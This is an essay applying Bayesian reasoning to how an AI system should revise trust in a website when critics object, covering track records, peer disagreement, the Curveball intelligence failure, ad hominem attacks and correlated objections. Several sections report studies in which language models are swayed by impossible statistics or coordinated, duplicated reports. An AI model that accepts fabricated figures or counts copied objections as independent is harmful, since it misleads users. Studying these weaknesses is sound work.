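Goldman suggests that experts' past records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. He argues that novices can use these records even though they lack the expertise to judge an answer when it is given, because a question that is beyond a novice at one time can be easy at another. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can conclude that the person has some special competence, without knowing how it works. Verdicts on websites can become checkable in the same way, for instance when a regulator fines the owner or an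 audit finds invented entries in a database.

People usually follow up only the sites that someone has flagged, so the available records give only the share of objections that proved correct. To turn that share into a likelihood ratio, the assistant also needs to know how common unreliable sites were among the ones the challenger looked at. The toxicologist was right in only 12 out of 28 objections, or 43%, but these objections are still informative because only 20% of the sites were unreliable to begin with. An objection raised the odds that a site was unreliable from 1/4 to 3/4, the same threefold shift as before.

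*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that Goldman's approach to judging experts reliably gives a novice a better-justified opinion. *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) accepts that people can gain knowledge from experts, but holds that the criteria for choosing between experts are ways of extending our trust, "not circumventing it". This seems right about credentials, because relying on a degree means relying on the university. It is less damaging to track records, although an assistant that learns about a fine or an audit from a news report is still trusting the reporter.

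### When source and challenger accuse each other

Suppose the site and the toxicologist accuse each other, like Jones and Smith in Pollock's example, and the assistant's trust in each is 0.80. Assume that a reliable party is always right about the other, and that an unreliable one makes an accusation half the time, whether or not it is true.

The toxicologist's accusation alone lowers trust in the site to 0.31. Once the site accuses the toxicologist in return, trust in each is 0.47. They can't both be reliable, and there is a 6% chance that neither is.

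The reply took the site no effort, yet it raised the assistant's trust in the site a lot. That increase is justified only if an unreliable site would often have left the accusation unanswered. If unreliable sites always reply, the reply is no evidence either way, and trust in the site should stay at 0.31. Before treating the accusation and the reply as cancelling out, the assistant should ask whether an unreliable site would have said the same thing.

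The closest philosophical debate is about *peer disagreement*, in which two people with the same evidence and equally good judgment reach different conclusions. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, starts with the *equal weight view*, that each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. On this view, if an agnostic gives the existence of God a probability of 0.5 and an atheist gives it 0.1, both should move to 0.3. The view is most appealing in simple cases, such as when two people with equally good eyesight see different horses win a close race, or when your thermometer reads 68 degrees and someone else's equally good one reads 72. It would be odd to favour the first reading just because the thermometer is yours.

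Kelly accepts this verdict about the thermometers but thinks the equal weight view is false in general. On his alternative, the *total evidence view*, what people should believe after a disagreement also depends on what the original evidence supports. If one person assessed that evidence well and the other badly, they don't have to settle on a belief halfway between their original ones.

If the assistant has only the two accusations to go on, its situation is like that of the thermometers. Usually it can also gather direct evidence, and a little of that easily outweighs the symmetry between the two speakers. Suppose it checks three of the site's statements against independent references and finds all three correct. An unreliable site that is right half the time would pass all three checks with probability 1/8, so trust in the site should rise from 0.47 to 0.88, and trust in the toxicologist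 should fall to 0.11.

A defender of equal weight can reply that the assistant may have checked badly and would be just as confident if it had. That is a good reason to allow for the assistant's errors, but not to ignore what it found. If it wrongly accepts one false statement in five, an unreliable site passes all three checks 22% of the time, and trust rises to 0.80 instead of 0.88. If it makes the same mistake on every page because it has misunderstood the subject, three checks provide little more evidence than one.

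Averaging two estimates also goes wrong when they rest on different evidence. Suppose the assistant and the toxicologist both began at 0.50, and each then found separate evidence about the site that took the assistant to 0.80 and the toxicologist to 0.60. The average is 0.70. But both pieces of evidence favour the site, so the toxicologist's lower estimate should raise the assistant's. Multiplying the odds, 4 × 1.5, gives 6, or a probability of 0.86. Before averaging, an assistant needs to know whether the challenger has seen the same pages.

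### Can the evidence leave the right level of trust open?

Kelly's case against equal weight depends partly on whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one level of confidence. He describes two people with the same evidence, one with a confidence of 0.7 and the other slightly lower, who each recognise that the other's figure is also reasonable. It seems strange that both must change their confidence when they meet. A defender of equal weight can avoid this problem by holding that only one figure was reasonable, a view called the *uniqueness thesis*, which Kelly rejects.

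A similar argument applies to trust. To estimate the toxicologist's hit and false-alarm rates, the assistant has to choose a set of past cases to count, which statisticians call a *reference class*. Suppose the toxicologist has flagged 60% of unreliable sites about additives and 10% of reliable ones. Among small sites run by volunteers, she has flagged 60% of the unreliable ones and 40% of the reliable ones. The health site belongs to both classes. Trust falls to 0.40 if the assistant uses the first class and to 0.73 if it uses the second. If the evidence favours neither class, the argument goes, it would be arbitrary to require the assistant to use one rather than the other, so either level of trust is rationally permissible.

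Scientists often keep working when several respectable statistical models give different answers, which suggests that the assistant doesn't have to suspend judgment here. Averaging the two results would require weights, and the evidence doesn't supply those either.

I think the argument does identify a real problem, but it proves less than it seems to.

The tie between reference classes is often temporary. An assistant that handles many objections can check which class better predicted the outcomes of earlier cases, or look for past verdicts on small additive sites in particular.

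The lack of weights also need not stop an assistant from choosing a level of trust. If the correct trust is p and the assistant states q, its expected Brier score is worse than the best possible by (p − q)². Choosing 0.40 when 0.73 is correct, or the reverse, worsens the score by about 0.11. Choosing the midpoint, 0.56, worsens it by at most 0.03 in either case. An assistant that aims to limit its worst error therefore has a reason to choose the middle over either end, without deciding how probable each end is.

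The range looks widest when one reference class suggests that the challenger is wrong more often than right. If the toxicologist's verdicts are right 80% of the time, whether or not the site is reliable, an objection lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.50. If they are right only 30% of the time, it raises trust to 0.90. But a low opinion of a challenger seldom justifies raising trust. An objection from someone who complains about everyone, for example, leaves trust at 0.80.

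Some uncertainty will remain, particularly when a case is unusual and the decision is urgent. Defenders of the argument suggest that practical considerations, such as the value of a relationship or the harm of misplaced trust, may then determine how much to trust someone. For an assistant that passes its estimates to other people, it seems better to keep those considerations out of the estimate. A parent asking about a child's allergy and a student writing an essay face different consequences if the site is wrong. Telling them that trust lies between 0.40 and 0.73 serves both better than giving a single number that already factors in the consequences for someone else.

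### The warnings about Curveball

In 2005 a US commission reported on why American intelligence agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. Much of its account of biological weapons concerns one informant, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who made up a story about mobile biological weapons factories. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002 US agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, and they relied mainly on him for the claim about mobile factories.

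Several people had raised doubts about the source. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service handling him had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling him said privately that the source might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this in public.

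These warnings differ in strength. Truthful informants also drink and behave erratically, so the hangover had a likelihood ratio not far below 1. The private remark deserved more weight because the speaker had sat in on Curveball's questioning. The best evidence came from satellite images, which by 2001 had shown two foreign services a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile units took. Analysts suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure put up to deceive them. That was possible, but if deception can explain any contradictory image, images can't count as evidence against a source.

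In December 2002 a CIA group chief argued at a meeting that nobody had properly vetted the source Curveball and that the agency shouldn't rely on him. She said the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and backed by another source. The group chief asked whether he could have learned some of what he knew from public sources, and the analyst questioned whether the group chief knew his reports well enough to judge him. The analyst prevailed, and the official who had called the meeting regarded her as the expert on the case. The analyst probably did know more about biological weapons. But a well-read liar could also produce technically accurate reports, so her knowledge was of limited use in judging whether he was lying.

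A listener at the end of 2002 could have known about the wall, the second service's doubts and the lack of regular access to Curveball. They could also have known that the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 calling one of the informants who seemed to confirm his story a fabricator. Investigators learned only after the invasion that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there, and that he was abroad in 1998 during a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed.

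The earlier evidence didn't prove that Curveball was lying, but an objection no better than the toxicologist's would have lowered trust in him from 0.80 to 0.57. He would still have been more likely reliable than not, but 0.57 is far too low for a "high confidence" judgment that rests almost entirely on one man. The doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations in February 2003. The division chief remembered warning the CIA's deputy director shortly before the speech, but the deputy director remembered no such conversation.

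People remember Curveball because the objectors were right. Commissions don't investigate informants whose colleagues doubted them but who turned out to be telling the truth. Curveball is a single case of a correct warning, so we can't use it to estimate the false-alarm rate of such warnings. To estimate that rate, an agency would have to review the informants whose reports later proved accurate and count how many of them somebody had called a fabricator.

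## How much do the stated grounds change the update?

The toxicologist has so far said only that the health site is unreliable. The reason could be anything from invented study results to the owner's bad manners, and the fall in trust from 0.80 to 0.57 averages over all the possible reasons.

An invented breakdown shows how far trust can differ from the average once the grounds are known. Suppose that 8 of the toxicologist's 28 objections to the 100 sites were about false results and 20 were about the people running the site. Seven of the 8 objections about false results were to unreliable sites, as were 5 of the 20 about the people. If the assistant learns that the objection to its own site is about false results, its trust should be 1/8, or 0.13. If the objection is about the people, its trust should be 15/20, or 0.75. Knowing the grounds also lowers the expected Brier score for these 28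 sites from 0.245 to 0.165.

A stated reason can weaken an objection. If the assistant asks for reasons and hears only that the owner is rude, trust should rise from 0.57 back towards 0.80, because a toxicologist who had found false results would normally have mentioned them. This doesn't apply when the challenger can't reveal the best reason, such as one a doctor learned from a patient.

### Five grounds and what they affect

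The *grounds* of an objection are the reasons the challenger gives for it. They differ in which of the source's statements they affect, whether they suggest random or biased errors, and how easily the hearer can check them.

| Ground | Statements it affects | Likely errors | Can the hearer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated data | The results in question, and anything else that depends on the source's honesty | Slanted | Sometimes, from records, raw data or impossible numbers |
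| Errors in past work | Statements on the same subject or produced by the same method | Usually random | Often, against an independent reference |
| No competence in the subject | Statements that rest on the source's own judgment of that subject | Mostly random | Qualifications easily, competence less so |
| Conflict of interest | Statements where the source gains from one answer | Slanted towards the gain | Often, from ownership records and disclosures |
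| Bad character | Statements the source has a motive to lie about, if the fault is dishonesty; otherwise very few | Slanted, if the fault is dishonesty | Seldom |

Fabrication is usually the most damaging ground for an objection, because a source that invented one result may have invented others. How widely the assistant should lower its trust depends on who did it. If one of the site's twenty writers made up a study, the assistant should stop relying on that writer's pages. It should lower its trust in the other nineteen only to the extent that the case suggests the site doesn't check its writers' work.

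A list of past errors means little unless we know how many statements the challenger checked. Suppose the site's expected accuracy is 0.80, an estimate with the weight of 10 checked statements, and the toxicologist reports three errors. If the toxicologist checked only those three statements, expected accuracy falls to 0.62. If the errors came from a random sample of 60 statements, the site got 57 right, and its expected accuracy should rise to 0.93.

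Lack of competence matters where a source relies on its own judgment. A retired accountant who runs a health site can still copy a regulator's list of banned additives correctly.

A conflict of interest affects some statements much more than others. If the site belongs to a company that sells additive-free food, its warnings about additives lose much of their value, but its statements that an additive is safe lose little, because the company had no motive to publish them falsely. Errors that share a slant are also harder to correct by checking more pages, because they mislead the reader in the same direction, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

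Bad character is often the weakest of these grounds. Cheating customers is some evidence that a source is also dishonest in what it publishes, but a bad temper is almost no evidence of that.

In practice, critics use some of these grounds far more often than others. Barnes, Neumann and Draznin-Nagy (2020), in *Source Related Argumentation Found in Science Websites*, counted 609 attacks on sources in 69 web documents about AIDS, climate change, genetically modified crops and vaccines. The most common type was an accusation of bad conduct, with 268 cases, about three-quarters of which concerned lying, hiding information, manipulating data or similar acts. Only 55 attacks concerned financial interests, 15 concerned expertise and 14 concerned ethics or character. Accusations of lying and concealment were about four times as frequent per word in documents that rejected mainstream science as in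 those that supported it. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that the ground that is most damaging when true is also one that people who are wrong often use, so an unproved accusation of fraud should count for much less than a proved one.

### Checking a ground instead of trusting the challenger

A challenger who gives grounds for an objection makes a factual claim, such as "this site published invented results", and infers from it that the site is unreliable. Until the assistant checks the factual claim, it is relying on the challenger's word.

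The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose 30% of unreliable sites and 1% of reliable ones have published fabricated results. A careful challenger accuses 60% of the sites that have done this and 2% of those that haven't. A careless challenger also accuses 60% of the sites that have, but 20% of those that haven't. The assistant starts with trust of 0.80 in a site and then hears the accusation.

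| Trust in the site | Careful challenger | Careless challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| After a check confirms the accusation | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| After a check refutes the accusation | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Before the check, the accusation is much stronger evidence when it comes from the careful challenger than from the careless one. People seem to combine an argument's content and its source's reliability in a broadly similar way. *Argument Content and Argument Source*, by Hahn, Harris and Corner, reports two experiments in which these factors had a multiplicative effect on how strong people found an argument.

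After the check, it no longer matters who made the accusation, because in this example each challenger accuses guilty sites equally often whether or not those sites are reliable overall. Confirmed fabrication has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.30, or 1/30, which reduces the odds from 4 to 0.13. If the accusation proves false, trust ends up slightly above 0.80, because many unreliable sites would have failed the same check.

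That result requires a perfect check. If the check gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, a confirmed accusation lowers trust to 0.13 if the careful challenger made it and to 0.26 if the careless one did. The challenger's credibility also matters for anything the assistant hasn't checked, such as a remark that the site has other, worse problems.

If a stated ground turns out to be false, the assistant should trust the challenger less. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% chance that the challenger is careful. The accusation alone lowers this to 21%, because careless challengers make many more accusations. If the assistant checks the accusation and finds it true, the figure returns to 50%. If the assistant finds it false, the figure falls to 9%, and the same challenger's next accusation, against another site that the assistant trusts at 0.80, should lower that trust only to 0.71. Without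 the earlier false accusation, trust would have fallen to 0.64.

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, similarly distinguishes verifying an argument from accepting testimony. If a reader can inspect a claim directly, as with a mathematical proof or an experiment with transparent methods, it shouldn't matter who makes it. If the reader can't, the speaker's expertise and motives are legitimate evidence. Loi argues that most of what AI systems encounter is testimony, so a general rule of ignoring sources would throw away useful information.

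Many checks fall between the two. Searching a database of published papers for a study cited on the health site requires trusting the database, but the search is still worthwhile if the database's error rate is lower or better known than the challenger's.

Language models don't always judge an argument separately from its speaker. Loi describes a preregistered study in which five chat models and an automated evaluator produced 2,976 ratings of policy arguments, with the same texts attributed to different organisations. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average strength of 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were 0.74 and 0.72. The gap differed so much between the texts that a fixed preference for one organisation can't explain it.

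Loi suggests that doubts about whether an organisation would really have made an argument affected the models' scores for the argument's strength. The models' written comments support this in some cases, but such comments may not show how a model reached its score. The effect also varied, and GPT-4o showed only small differences.

The study was about policy arguments, but an assistant could easily make a similar mistake with objections. It might treat "this study has no control group" as a weaker criticism when it comes from an unlikely critic, even if it can read the criticized study itself. It would do better to ask first whether the ground is true and how much it would matter if so, and to consider the challenger's credibility only for the parts it can't check.

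### Grounds the assistant already knew

Suppose the assistant already knew that a company selling additive-free food owns the health site, and took this into account when it set its trust at 0.80. The toxicologist then objects, citing only the site's ownership. Trust should stay at about 0.80, because lowering it to 0.57 would count the same fact twice.

The same mistake can happen after a check. In the invented example, confirmed fabrication lowered trust to 0.12. If the assistant then applied the toxicologist's usual likelihood ratio of 1/3, trust would fall to 0.04. But the toxicologist objected because of the fabrication, so the objection adds nothing unless the toxicologist had other reasons.

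Even when the assistant already knew the expert's reason for objecting, the expert may have new information about how much that reason matters. The toxicologist may know that companies in this trade distort their health pages far more often than the assistant had assumed. The assistant should then correct its original estimate of what the ownership implies about the source's reliability, and its trust may fall a good deal.

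If the toxicologist objects without giving a reason, the assistant can't tell whether the reason is one it already knew. If, after hearing the objection, it thinks there is a 50% chance that the toxicologist was thinking only of the ownership, its trust should be halfway between 0.80 and 0.57, or about 0.69. Asking for the reason would settle the question, but only if the assistant has a record of what its 0.80 was based on.

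### Are attacks on the person legitimate?

Dishonesty, incompetence and self-interest are faults of whoever is behind a statement, not of the statement itself. Logic textbooks traditionally treat attacks on such faults as a fallacy, the *ad hominem* argument. According to *pragma-dialectics*, a theory of argument as a discussion with rules for resolving a disagreement, these attacks are fallacious because they break those rules, and they shouldn't change anyone's belief in the conclusion.

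*Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments on this theory by Frans van Eemeren and others. Participants judged direct abuse to be the most unreasonable kind of attack and accusations of inconsistency the least, with attacks on motives in between. But people are more tolerant when an attack resembles a fair question about expertise. In one dialogue, a museum curator says a renovated building is safe, and a journalist replies that the curator may know about art but not about building safety. Participants rated attacks like this as neither reasonable nor unreasonable on a seven-point scale.

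For a Bayesian, the effect of the journalist's remark depends on how the curator reached that opinion. It removes most of the reason to believe the opinion if the curator was guessing, but very little if the curator was repeating an engineer's report. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Informal Argumentation* (Karaslaan, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general formula, in which an argument from a completely unreliable speaker has a likelihood ratio of 1. A successful ad hominem attack therefore weakens the argument without giving evidence that its conclusion is false.

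Experiments on belief change mostly support the Bayesian account. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, adapted van Eemeren's experiment to measure how far each attack changed people's beliefs instead of how reasonable it seemed. They concluded that pragma-dialectics could not explain the results and that people are "extremely sensitive to the epistemic relevance of evidence". They also doubt that jurors can ignore a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to.

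The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an attack can be unfair in a discussion and still contain relevant information. *Rational argument, rational inference* makes the general point that an argument can fail because its evidence is weak or because one party won't let the other speak. Rules of discussion might require an assistant to give the site's owners a chance to reply, while Bayes' rule governs how much the assistant trusts the site after hearing both sides.

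People respond to relevant attacks, but they don't necessarily give each one the right weight. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their evidence. They asked 439 students, and then 199 adults from a more varied sample, to rate unfamiliar scientific claims on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". In one claim, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some participants saw the claim alone, and others also saw one of six criticisms. The table uses the foot powder as an example, but the figures are averages over twelve claims.

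| Criticism | Fall in support, students | Fall in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Dr Martinez fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Dr Martinez fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The manufacturer pays Dr Martinez as a consultant | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Dr Martinez's degree is from a university with very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
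| Many researchers in the field consider Dr Martinez sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The effects of the first four criticisms did not differ to a statistically significant degree, and neither of the last two had a significant effect. The researchers had expected fabrication in the study itself to do the most damage, a flaw in the evidence to do less, and purely personal attacks to do noticeably less still.

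If one attack has already removed most of a claim's support, a second can remove little more, which may be why fabricated data in the study was no more damaging than a missing control group. Treating a consulting fee as equally serious is harder to justify, because the fee is a reason to suspect the evidence, while a study with no control group provides hardly any evidence.

Participants also seem to have been wrong to respond so weakly to incompetence, because a sloppy researcher is more likely to have got the result wrong, even if nobody can say in which direction. They almost ignored the remark about sloppiness, which is the closest of the six criticisms to the toxicologist's bare objection because it reports what other experts think without giving their reasons. However, participants rated attitudes rather than probabilities, and the questionnaire presented the criticisms as facts. The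 experiment therefore shows how people weigh grounds they accept, but not how they decide whether to believe a challenger.

### Objections full of technical detail

A challenger can also make a ground sound convincing by adding statistics. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) studied whether language models check such numbers. In more than a million trials, models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, then gave their own estimates. The scenarios concerned the share of customers a company keeps, the return on advertising, and how common a disease is.

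One of the four sources was an analyst. In some versions the analyst gave only a figure. In others the analyst described a sensible method, with no statistics, valid statistics or impossible ones. In two more versions, the analyst used technical jargon from a method unsuited to the question. The researchers also varied how many of the other sources agreed with the analyst.

The impossible statistics were ones the described study could not have produced. In one case, the analyst reported a rate of 75% from 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error for such a sample is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should be about 3.5 points wide instead of 0.06. In the advertising scenario, the analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment that divided 14 regions into two groups of seven. There are only 3,432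 ways to do that, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the disease scenario, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97, higher than the accuracy of the measurements allowed.

The researchers first asked six models to review the analyst's claim on its own. All six identified the problem with the confidence interval at least 95% of the time. Five identified the impossible correlation at least 75% of the time, while GPT-5.4 identified it 20% of the time. None identified the impossible p-value more than 23% of the time. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so the researchers counted only answers that named the specific flaw.

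Yet the models made little use of this ability when combining four sources. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on a scale where 0 means the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources and 1 means it matched the analyst's. When nobody agreed with the analyst, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the analyst's influence was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Unsuitable jargon had little effect, so technical language alone doesn't explain the influence of the impossible statistics.

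In the customer scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its written reasoning, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases. In one, it called the interval suspicious and then estimated 52–55%, close to the analyst's 49% and far below the other sources' average of about 82%.

Measurements inside two of the models suggest that information about the error was lost. When the claim appeared alone, a simple classifier using the models' internal activity separated valid from impossible statistics with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. In the four-source chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The information might still have been present in a form that this kind of classifier can't detect.

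Telling the models to evaluate all sources critically made almost no difference. Telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered the analyst's influence in several models, but usually by about as much when the statistics were valid as when they were impossible. In GPT-5.4, for example, influence fell by 0.19 with impossible statistics and 0.15 with valid ones. Opus 4.5 was the exception: influence fell by 0.24 with impossible statistics and only 0.05 with valid ones.

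The researchers also tried a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for, which nobody would have in a real case.

| Analyst's influence, without → with the checklist | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
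| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism instead of discernment. "Blanket" seems too strong for the checklist, which widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, though it also made Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 less willing to trust valid ones. The word fits the more realistic instruction better, since that instruction clearly widened the gap only in Opus. These models' successors may do better.

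The experiment didn't include objections to a source, so applying its results to them is an inference. A challenger might report that an audit of 2,400 statements on the health site found 31% of them false, with a 95% confidence interval from 30.97% to 31.03%. The correct interval is about 29% to 33%. If models treat this report as they treated the analyst's, it could lower their trust in the site nearly as much as a genuine audit would. The danger is probably greatest when nobody else has criticised the site, because how the analyst presented the figure mattered most when the analyst stood alone.

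By the same inference, a general instruction to distrust statistics would be a poor defence, because it would also weaken the effect of honest audits. It would probably be better to take each checkable ground out of the conversation, recalculate the numbers with ordinary code, and return only the result. That would catch the impossible interval, but not a dishonest challenger who invented an audit and reported a plausible interval of 29% to 33%. To catch an invented audit, the assistant would need the list of statements the challenger claims to have audited, so it could check some itself.

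## How much do several objections count when they are not independent?

Four more toxicologists now tell the assistant that the health site is unreliable. Each has the same record as the first, a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If all five judged the site independently, each objection cuts the odds that the site is reliable to a third of their previous value, and trust falls from 0.80 to 0.02. If the other four only repeated the first one's verdict, their objections add no evidence, and trust stays at 0.57.

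Objections to a site are *dependent* if, once you know whether the site is reliable, one objection still changes how likely another is. Toxicologists who have never heard of one another will tend to flag the same sites because unreliable sites attract more objections, but that alone doesn't make their objections dependent.

### How objections come to be linked

Copying is the simplest case of objections that are not independent. If one toxicologist posts a verdict on a site and four others repost it without looking at the site, the reposts add no evidence about the site.

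Copying is common and can be hard to detect. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy in another outlet. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were copies of a news-agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Most of the rest were false matches. The method compares wording, so it caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten.

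Objections share an origin when several people each draw their own conclusion from the same evidence. Suppose an audit flags 70% of unreliable sites and 10% of reliable ones, and all five toxicologists rely on it. Each objects 80% of the time if the audit flagged the site and about 13% of the time if it didn't, which gives the usual objection rates of 60% for unreliable sites and 20% for reliable ones. A second objection is useful because it raises the probability that the audit flagged the site. By the third, the assistant is almost sure that it did, and further objections can't show whether the audit was right. A flag from the audit has a likelihood ratio of 1/7, so trust can't fall below 0.36, however many of the audit's readers object.

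Challengers who share methods or training may make the same mistakes, even if they examine the site separately. Suppose all five learned to assess websites at one school, and there is a 50% chance that its method is sound. If it is, graduates flag 85% of unreliable sites and 5% of reliable ones. If it isn't, they flag 35% of both. Five objections then lower trust from 0.80 to 0.04, almost as far as independent ones would, because graduates with a useless method would seldom all object to the same site. But if the assistant later learns that the method is useless, its trust should return to 0.80.

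Shared motives can make experts' objections dependent even if the experts have never been in contact. Suppose the five toxicologists run competing websites and all object to 1% of sites, good or bad, for commercial reasons, but otherwise judge independently. Five objections then lower trust only to 0.32. All five would mistakenly object to a reliable site in good faith about 3 times in 10,000, so when they all object to a reliable site, commercial motives are a much more likely explanation than chance.

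| Link between the objections | Trust after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one verdict | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| One audit | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| One school | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| A shared motive on 1% of sites | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| None | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When objectors share a motive, trust is higher after five objections than after three. If ten such competitors all objected, trust would be 0.71, because ten honest toxicologists would almost never all flag even an unreliable site. Unanimous agreement can therefore be a reason to doubt the objections. The link between objectors, which is most extreme in a coordinated attack, may not show in the wording of their objections. Metales and colleagues call it an open problem when outlets agree on a false claim without copying one another.

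The table is a reason to ask each challenger what the objection is based on before counting objections. This matters even more with AI agents, because they can produce more reports with almost no effort. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proposes counting a new report only for what it adds to the reports already received. In Bara's experiments, adding reports based on the same evidence made a method that assumed independence severely overconfident, while adding independent lines of evidence removed the problem. A tool for deleting duplicates didn't help much, because it responded strongly to how the reports were presented and barely to where their evidence came from.

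### The effective number of objections

Often the assistant can't tell which of these links applies. It may still know, from past verdicts, how strongly the challengers' errors are correlated. Clemen and Winkler derived a formula in 1985 for how many independent sources a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If each source's estimate has variance σ², the average of the k estimates has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average of n independent estimates with the same variance σ² has variance σ²/n. Setting the two averages' variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

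With five objections and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 5/3, or 1.67. Raising the likelihood ratio of 1/3 to the power 1.67 gives 0.16, so the odds fall from 4 to 0.64 and trust falls to about 0.39.

As the number of objections k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.5, therefore, any number of objections counts for at most two independent ones, and trust never falls below 0.31. Even a weak correlation matters when there are many objections. At ρ = 0.1, 100 objections count for about nine.

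The formula assumes normally distributed errors with the same variance for every source. An objection is a yes-or-no verdict, so the result here is only an approximation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) give an exact yes-or-no case in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, where three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 count as 1.70 independent ones. The formula gives 1.88.

The approximation can be much worse than that. In the example with competing websites, the correlation between any two challengers is below 0.04 once you know whether the site is reliable. The formula would therefore treat the five objections as nearly independent and give a trust of 0.04 or less, when the right answer is 0.32. How often two challengers err together is a poor guide to how often all of them do, especially when the shared cause is rare but affects everyone.

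### Reviewers who did not object

An assistant can also miscount by leaving out reviewers who found nothing wrong with the site. A more cautious toxicologist might flag 30% of unreliable sites and 5% of reliable ones. If nobody else has reviewed the site, this toxicologist's objection has a likelihood ratio of 1/6 and lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.40.

Suppose that five such toxicologists reviewed the site independently and only one objected. Each of the other four had a 95% chance of not objecting if the site was reliable and a 70% chance if it was unreliable, so each non-objection multiplies the odds that the site is reliable by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Four of them multiply the odds by 3.4. With the one objection included, trust ends at 0.69.

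With the first toxicologist's rates, a single objection among five reviewers would raise trust to 0.96. On average, five such reviewers make one objection to a reliable site and three to an unreliable one, so the assistant should expect a single objection if the site is reliable.

The assistant often sees only the objection. A complaints page doesn't list satisfied readers, and somebody who asks five AI models to review a site may pass on only the critical answer. If the assistant knows that five cautious toxicologists reviewed the site and at least one objected, but doesn't know how many did, its trust should be 0.52. If it wrongly assumes that the objector was the only reviewer, its trust will be too low, at 0.40. So when an objection arrives alone, it is worth asking who else reviewed the source.

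Silences can depend on one another too. If the four silent reviewers all relied on a single assessment, their silence counts once, and trust should be about 0.475 instead of 0.69.

### How people judge experts who share a background

People seem to revise their beliefs in roughly the right direction when they learn that several experts share a background. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) asked 100 people how likely it was that the UK stock market would crash within six months, and that Norway's salmon population would grow within five years. Their average estimates were 0.32 for the crash and 0.81 for the salmon growth. They then read statements from three economists or three biologists in turn, each completely certain that the event would happen.

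The first economist to predict a crash lost credibility, then regained it as the other two agreed. Similarly, in the school example above, one objection to a site that the assistant trusts lowers the probability that the school's method is sound from 0.50 to 0.38, but five objections raise it to 0.94. Bovens and Hartmann's model, which the researchers were testing, predicts this fall and later rise for unlikely claims.

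The researchers then told participants that all three experts had studied at the same school and followed the same theories. When the school had a bad reputation, participants lowered their belief in the event and their opinion of the experts. When it had an excellent reputation, belief in the crash fell less, and belief in the salmon growth did not fall.

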